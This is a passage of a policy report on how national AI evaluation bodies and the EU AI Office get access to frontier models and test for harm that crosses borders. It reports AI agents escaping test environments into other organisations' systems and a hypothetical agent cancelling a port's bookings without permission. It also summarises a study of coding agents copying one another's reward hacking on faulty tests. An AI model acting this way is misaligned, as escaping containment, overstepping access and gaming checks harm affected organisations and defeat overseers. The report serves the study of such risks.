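# Limits of national AI evaluation bodies in handling risks that cross borders

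## What national AI evaluation bodies do and which risks cross borders

A national AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models and informs its government about what they can do and how they might cause harm. Britain set up the first in 2023, and other governments followed over the next two years. These bodies focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. Because that level rises as the technology improves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

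A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people in almost every country use them. A fault or misuse in one country can therefore cause damage in another, but each national body answers to a single government.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards resist misuse. Testers start with a question about harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, asks how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, and whether they can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Testers turn the question into tasks with checkable outcomes, run the model on them repeatedly, score the results and compare them with a baseline, often a person doing the same task without the model. Evaluators call the difference uplift. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments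 until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

Agents need a different kind of test. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps, with little human intervention. Testers have to build an environment for it to work in, such as a simulated company network, and record what it does there. Scores can mislead, because an agent that finds a shortcut to the expected answer demonstrates little of the skill being tested. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US evaluation body, researches this kind of cheating. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

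Developers also test their own models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two reasons for additional public testing. Companies' tests follow no common standard of quality, and some tests that bear on national security require sensitive information that only authorised government bodies may handle.

AISI works with developers on the safety of their models, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and releases much of its testing software. DSIT, its parent ministry in 2025–26, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI turns its work into guidelines and voluntary standards, and has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase.

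These bodies' findings are only advice, so a finding that a model is dangerous does not oblige the developer to delay its release unless another authority has a law it can use to require this. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that because companies cooperate by choice, AISI cannot be sure that it will see a new model before the public does, that it will hear about incidents, or that anything will happen when it disagrees with the developer about a model's safety.

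### The main bodies and their powers

Most evaluation bodies are laboratories, or networks of laboratories, inside or close to government. The main exception is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. The British and American rows below describe the bodies as they stood in autumn 2026. The other rows describe each body as its government set it up, except where a later date appears.

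| Body | Founded | Size, budget or form | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | 2023 | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | No |
| US: CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | 2023 | $11.0m in 2026 | No; works by voluntary agreement |
| EU: AI Office | 2024 | More than 125 staff (2025) | Yes; can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines |
| France: INESIA | 2025 | Joint structure of existing state bodies | Not at founding |
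| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Part of the state IT promotion agency | Not at founding |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute | Not at founding |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | Not at founding |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m over five years | Not at founding |
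| Australia: AI Safety Institute | 2025 (announced) | A$29.9m | Not at founding |
| India: AI Safety Institute | 2025 | Network of universities and research institutes | Not at founding |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | Association of existing laboratories and institutes | Not itself; China's internet regulator has separate powers |

The majority of the most advanced AI models come from firms headquartered in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted. Yet AISI's budget is about eight times the $11.0 million that *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports for the American centre. Both budgets may grow. The US administration has requested $28.0 million for the American centre for 2027, and the British government promised AISI a further £120 million in October 2026, according to *UK pledges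 more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News).

CAISI has problems besides funding. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still issues guidance. Its official list of tasks includes evaluating threats to US national security and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, but no duty to warn other countries.

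An executive order of June 2026 created a second American testing process alongside the centre's, a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement for lacking outside validation. Developers take part voluntarily. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other governments therefore cannot tell from public documents which models the US government considers capable enough to need this assessment.

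In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products wherever in the world they are (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A month later the MPs still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Much of the law and commentary on frontier models concerns "systemic risk", a phrase with two established meanings that pick out different dangers.

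The older meaning comes from finance, where it is the risk that one failure will spread through connected institutions until it damages the wider economy. A bank that cannot repay its lenders leaves them short of cash. They sell assets to raise it, which lowers prices and causes losses even at institutions that never dealt with the first bank. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw money from other funds.

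The EU AI Act instead ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build products on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk on further grounds, including their number of business users.

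A risk can be systemic under the Act but not in the financial sense, or the reverse. If a frontier model could help a small group make a biological weapon, that may well be a systemic risk under the Act, even though no institution depends on the model. If a cheap model handled payroll for thousands of employers, its failure would be systemic in the financial sense, but its capabilities might be far below the Act's threshold. These rules would then apply only if the Commission designated the model. Financial contagion also has no built-in border, whereas the Act requires an impact on the EU market, so harm confined to Kenya or Brazil would not qualify.

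For dealings between states, it is more useful to define systemic risk broadly, as a risk of harm that spreads through many organisations or countries instead of staying with one user or firm. Qiao and colleagues similarly describe risks that accumulate and amplify one another across tools, organisations and social networks. The Act's definition matters where the AI Office's legal powers are at issue.

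### Four routes across a border

The host state is the country whose law and government a developer mainly answers to. An affected state is a country where harm from a model occurs or is likely, wherever the developer built it. One country can be both, and a single incident can have many affected states. How the harm crossed the border greatly affects who notices it and who can stop it.

In most cross-border use, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Suppose a chain of clinics in Kenya uses a medical assistant from a Californian company, and an update causes it to recommend doses that are too high for children. Kenyan doctors will see the harm first, but the usage records and the means of reversing the update are in California. Authorities there are therefore well placed to act if someone tells them about the harm.

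That control ends once a copy of the model itself is in another country. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Copies cross borders when someone steals the weights or when the developer publishes them for download, which makes the model open-weight. Suppose a Canadian company publishes its model's weights, and a criminal group removes the safeguards and uses the model to extort hospitals in Brazil. The company can take down the original file, but the group's copy still works. The British MPs raised this problem when they described open-weight models, many of them Chinese, as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

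Open weights let evaluation bodies test a model without asking permission. The American centre evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later. An evaluation body that has to wait for the public release can still warn users and guide defenders, but its results come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

An AI agent can cause harm in a country where nobody has chosen to use the model. Suppose a freight company in Chile asks an agent, built on an American model, to find cheaper shipping. The agent enters a Dutch port's booking system without permission and cancels other companies' places. The port's staff see that bookings are missing but cannot immediately tell that an AI model was responsible, or which one. The US now has an interest as the host state, the Netherlands as the affected state, and Chile as the country where the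 user is.

They may also have little time. The British government warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving agents could develop "quicker and wider" than the emergencies for which governments have prepared. The concern has a basis, since by November 2026 the MPs could cite incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

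The last route is shared dependence, which requires neither an attacker nor a disobedient agent. Suppose ambulance services, customs offices and banks in a dozen countries use software from different suppliers that all rely on the same model. A faulty update makes the model misread addresses. Ambulances go to the wrong streets in one country while parcels pile up at the border of another, and each organisation at first assumes that only it is affected. *Safer together*, a 2024 essay on cooperation between evaluation bodies, warned of such cascading effects, in which an incident in one region spreads through a globally integrated AI system.

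The risk from many organisations depending on the same model is the closest parallel to systemic risk in finance, and the hardest case for a body that tests models one at a time. The danger depends partly on how many organisations use the model, which a laboratory test of the model alone does not measure. Shutting the model down may not be safe either, because an ambulance service that relies on it and has no fallback would lose its dispatch system.

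### The steps in handling a cross-border risk

In the Kenyan example, an evaluation body first needs access to the medical assistant, preferably before the update goes out. It then has to test the assistant under conditions like those in Kenyan clinics, including the languages staff use and the medicines they stock. If it finds the fault, it has to share the finding beyond its own ministers, possibly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members already compare testing methods. Somebody must judge how severe the problem is and whether any law requires a report. A warning then has to reach a Kenyan office that can act on it. Finally, the company and both governments have to limit the harm by reversing the update, alerting clinics and finding the children who received the wrong dose.

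Events will not always follow this order. If no one tests the assistant before the update, the first evidence may be a sick child in Nairobi, and information then has to go the other way, from the affected state to the host state and the developer. The six steps remain the same: access, testing, sharing, judging severity, warning and limiting harm.

Governments are better prepared for some of these steps than for others. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gaps were also particularly evident in emergency response and in sharing risk information across borders.

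## Getting access to a model

An evaluation body that wants to test the Kenyan clinics' medical assistant before the update goes out depends on the access the developer gives it. An ordinary paid account lets testers see the assistant as a doctor would, while having the model's weights lets them run it privately, retrain it and study its internal workings. Most governments that test frontier models get access between these two levels, by agreement with the developer. The EU can legally demand more, though perhaps not before a model's release.

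### What each level of access shows

| Access to | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | How the model behaves for ordinary users, with its safeguards on | What it could do without the safeguards; any problem in time to affect the release |
| A version before release | The same, while the developer can still delay or change the model | Whether the released version will behave the same way |
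| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the safeguards hold up in practice |
| Internal models that the developer has not released and may never release | What the most capable systems can do, and what risks arise during development | How the public would use them |
| Activity logs | What the model did in real use or in the developer's own tests, and when | What it would do in situations that have not yet come up |
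| Weights | Whether retraining strips out the safeguards, and what happens inside the model as it answers | How many organisations rely on the model, and for what |

Testers want versions without safeguards because a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can assess national security risks thoroughly.

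Tests before release can go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

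Logs matter most after an incident. In September 2026 Anthropic published its own review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. An outsider who has the review but not the logs has to trust the company's account of what its models did and how often.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after release and for joint research. They also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part. By May 2026 the centre had completed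 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

NIST announced no requirement for developers to submit every model, allow a minimum time for testing or wait for the results before release, and the executive order of June 2026 did not create one. The order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The administration had earlier considered 90 days. The order also expressly rules out its use to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Still, participation is likely to be close to mandatory in practice, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

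Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and has received a good deal of it. Besides the two versions of Mythos Preview, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Next Web. Comparable American organisations did get access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

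British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, expected more refusals. He argued that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that it can see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the British government replied that its testing institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

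The refusal shows that British officials had no way to insist on access, although one refusal does not establish a policy. A month later, the British government proposed a legal power to inspect AI companies abroad. The refusal also kept the better-funded of the two countries' evaluation bodies out of pre-release testing. The Next Web reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent".

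### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

The restricted release of Mythos Preview in spring 2026 sharply divided governments. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and agencies used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Membership did not give a member's government a right to evaluate the model.

Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April. The US government evidently had access to it too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that Anthropic's engineers had reportedly helped the National Security Agency use the model in cyber operations. CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic, but NIST did not name the unreleased models that CAISI had evaluated.

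The European Commission had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. The Commission's spokesperson did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether it had formally requested Mythos. The Decoder wrote that only the British institute had been able to test Mythos directly. By that account, the evaluation bodies of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia had no access either, although all four countries are close American allies.

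In early June Anthropic offered the EU access, but the offer was void within days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the models that followed the preview. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. On 26 June the company said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a select group of American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

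American officials were worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse advanced models, which is a serious reason to control access. But a licence requirement for every foreign person applies equally to an allied government's laboratory and a hostile intelligence service until somebody grants an exception. Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign evaluation bodies weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis and does nothing to prepare the US for one.

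The order also unsettled governments that had never had access to the model. According to the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). The request was modest, since it covered only information and not the models themselves.

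Private organisations did better at getting access than most public testers. At a European Parliament hearing covered in White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, an Anthropic representative said that Project Glasswing had about 150 members in more than 15 countries by mid-July. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, about five months after the British institute first tested the preview. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

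### The EU's power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access it can require for an evaluation:

- use of the model through an application programming interface, the connection that lets other software send it requests
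- internal access, up to and including every level that the developer's own employees have
- the source code and the weights
- the computers and software that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running.

The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The developer may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the work. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train the next version to pass them.

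The Commission's power to access models goes further on paper than any voluntary agreement described above, but using it takes people. In June 2026, only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but when it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This may count against some of the most experienced evaluators.

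So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in an interview that several Chinese companies were among those that had to answer (reported in Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*).

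In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which the companies' agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

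On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations, which can end in fines, might open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The incidents happened during tests inside the companies, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies there. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, explains the argument that it does not, which rests on three of the Act's definitions. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places such a model on the market. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU. Together, the definitions suggest that the duties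 to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only when it is released.

Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The disagreement is over whether the duty to assess risk applies to each model, which would leave an unreleased model outside the Act, or to a company that already sells powerful models in the EU. In the second case, the Commission can argue that the company's risk assessment should cover how it develops and tests its next model.

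The answer also affects access, because the July regulation lets the Commission demand the weights of a general-purpose AI model. If an unreleased model does not legally count as one, the EU would have no right to access it while the developer is deciding whether to launch it, and could demand the weights only after release. A restricted release such as that of Mythos is less clear-cut, because supplying the model to even a few partners in the EU might count as placing it on the market.

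American state laws have moved towards covering development. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law lists development among the activities that make a company subject to it, although the main disclosure duties in these laws still depend on deployment.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two companies gave private organisations closer access than they had announced for most governments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

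OpenAI gave access to a wider group of evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If publication is delayed, a foreign government that relies on the published report will get its warning late.

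Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an evaluation. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot check METR's conclusion.

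The comparison with bank examiners is also generous to Anthropic, because a bank examiner works for a public authority under a law the bank cannot renegotiate, whereas METR has access under terms Anthropic agreed to. Private evaluators can still find problems that no government would have seen, but a government that wants to act on those findings will need its own access to the evidence.

### Voluntary access compared with compulsion

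Voluntary access has been the faster way to begin testing. CAISI had its first agreements within about a year of its creation, while the AI Office's powers over these models began more than two years after the AI Act was adopted. The British institute tested Mythos Preview the month it was announced. But speed depends on the developer's willingness, and ENISA, which also relied on voluntary access, waited until September.

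Companies may also be more open when they do not face a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in a report carried by Euronext. The formal requests came more than two months later. A company that expects a fine has reason to let its lawyers draft each answer and to disclose no more than the question requires. However, the AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate, and without legal powers it could only have asked again.

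A legal power to compel access can reach more developers than voluntary agreements. CAISI's announced agreements involve five companies, whereas the AI Office has questioned more than 30, including Chinese developers that have little reason to volunteer models to a Western government. A legal power also remains in force when a company's management changes or governments quarrel. Britain had no such power when it did not receive Mythos 5.1. However, the power's value depends on how well regulators can check what developers tell them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

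American practice lies between the two. CAISI cannot compel anyone to provide access, but the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market with a letter. According to ITPro, Anthropic offered the government expanded early access as part of the effort to end the export controls. Other governments cannot apply that pressure to an American company.

The host state can also block another government's legal demand. If the AI Office's powers had been in force in mid-June, it could have ordered Anthropic to give European evaluators access to Mythos 5 while American law forbade the company to do so without a licence. Anthropic would have had to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from Europe. A European statute alone cannot solve that problem, so Europe also needs an understanding with Washington that evaluation by an allied public body is a permitted use.

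Compulsory powers work best when they guarantee a minimum level of access and voluntary agreements provide earlier and closer access. No government outside the US yet has both for American models. The EU comes closest, but its right to see a model before release is in dispute.

The table below shows what each government could see of one unreleased American model in early December 2026.

| | US, as host state | UK, as an ally with voluntary access | EU | A state with neither agreement nor law |
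|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version due for release | Usually, by agreement | If the developer offers it | If the developer offers it; the power to demand it is in dispute | No |
| A version with safeguards off | Frequently, by agreement | If the developer offers it | As above | No |
| Logs of the developer's internal tests | If the developer shares them | If the developer shares them | The AI Office has asked about such tests; its right to answers is in dispute | No |
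| Weights | No announced right | No announced right | Can demand them once the model is on the EU market | Only if the developer later publishes them |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, but it risks official pressure | Yes, as with Mythos 5.1 | Yes before release, if the research exemption applies; no afterwards | It has nothing to refuse |

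## Testing for harm that may appear in another country

Suppose the American evaluation body gets the clinics' medical assistant before the update goes out, has enough time to test it, and can use a version without safeguards. It tests the assistant in English against American treatment guidelines and finds no serious fault. That result can be correct, but the Kenyan health ministry can learn little from it because the test left out the conditions that would cause the harm.

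### What a sound national test leaves out

Laboratories usually test a model by itself. In real use, the model may exchange messages and finished work with models that other companies run, some of them abroad, and its behaviour may change as a result.

Language is another gap in testing, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili, and translating a question can remove the detail that made it dangerous. For this reason, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 summary of talks between evaluation bodies, recommends considering several languages and cultures.

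The assistant also depends on local systems. In Nairobi it may read a different list of medicines, take patients' weights from a different records system and answer questions from nurses who have no doctor nearby. An American laboratory could imitate all this only if somebody in Kenya described it first.

Test results also become outdated, as the British institute's first result for Mythos Preview did within weeks, when a newer version performed better. Users can also create risks that nobody measured, as when a clinic connects the assistant to a pharmacy's ordering system a month after the test.

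More testing of the same kind does not close these gaps. A thousand extra questions in English would make the estimate for English more precise but would not improve the estimate for Kiswahili.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The evidence on testing models in isolation improved in November 2026. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that used a trick to pass.

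In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file listing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted it, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer checked the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed them a method that worked. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated.

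Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round, and the networks did not mark any work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

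The network figures are weaker evidence of cause than the smaller experiments, because Vaid fixed the behaviour of only 65 agents in each network (the planted cheater and 64 honest agents) and left the other 191 to act on their own. When Vaid controlled what agents saw, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

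These agents were not operating across a border, but cheating could spread between them just by their reading each other's work, which agents in different countries can also do. Suppose a Chilean freight company's agent and a Dutch port's agent share a booking record. If each country's evaluation body tested only its own country's agent, both might correctly report a cheating rate of 7%. Neither would know how often an agent would cheat after seeing the other do so successfully.

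Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. A national body can do that in its own laboratory with any models it can access. But it would need information from companies and governments abroad to learn which agents interact in deployment, and under what conditions.

### The international network of evaluation bodies

Governments work on such problems together mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but the Network dates its establishment to its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have their own evaluation bodies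 but are not members.

The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Britain also became the Network's coordinator. The original mission, as quoted in *Safer together*, was to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, which could have covered much more than measurement. That essay expressed the hope that members would also arrange a rapid joint response to AI failures, but the December 2025 announcement did not include this task.

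The narrower focus helps because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count a model's successes, and a shared method is useful even to a country that has no access to the model. But the Network cannot order a test or make a member release a result, and agreeing on methods does not give members access to each other's evidence.

### Three joint tests

Members have also tested models together, first in a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean bodies tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts that weren't in the text it had to work from. They learned that small differences in method could noticeably affect the results for the same model.

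Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which dealt directly with language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij et al., 2026) describes it. The participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. People and an AI grader judged the answers.

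The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, which makes it harder for a country to rely on automated tests in its own language. A poor score in Telugu might mean that the model is unsafe in that language or that the grader is inaccurate in it. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

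In the third exercise, later in 2025, the participants moved on to testing agents. According to Seah and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open-weight and closed models. They mainly wanted to study the problems of running such tests, so the exercise provides little evidence of how dangerous the models were.

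The first two exercises used models that anybody could download. This made it easy for every member to take part, but avoided the harder problem of sharing a model its developer has not released.

### What the members have agreed

By February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, check the quality of the results, and report uncertainty. They also agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and write the main findings so that people outside the field can understand them.

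Several questions that UK AISI listed as open matter more for harm abroad. Members had not settled what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold, since a detailed account of a dangerous test can help someone reproduce the danger. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not agreed on how to do it. The Kenyan assistant is one such system, because its advice depends on the model, the list of medicines, the patient records and the software that connects them.

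In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. The advice is not legally binding and is written for outside evaluators who are using existing automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers.

Much of the advice concerns what the Network calls capability elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and settings until a test shows what the model can do at the level the evaluator wants to measure. Scores are inflated if evaluators tune their instructions on the same questions they later report on. The Network therefore suggests three separate sets of questions, with a handful for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning the method and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

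Other recommendations would let a second country check the work. Evaluators should:

- keep full logs, with the model version, the settings and the company that hosted the model
- record whether the safeguards were on
- compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample
- run several attempts at each question and report the uncertainty
- look for cheating and for signs that the model has recognised a test.

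The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, tests of how a model tends to behave on its own, or how to interpret results. The members have therefore explained how to run only the simplest kind of test, but much of the concern about cross-border harm involves agents and safeguards.

Individual members have started on the rest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three papers that came out around the Seoul meeting. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous data and for methods of defeating safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test would inform and which results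 would change it. The Network plans to work on AI agents next.

### When one country can accept another's result

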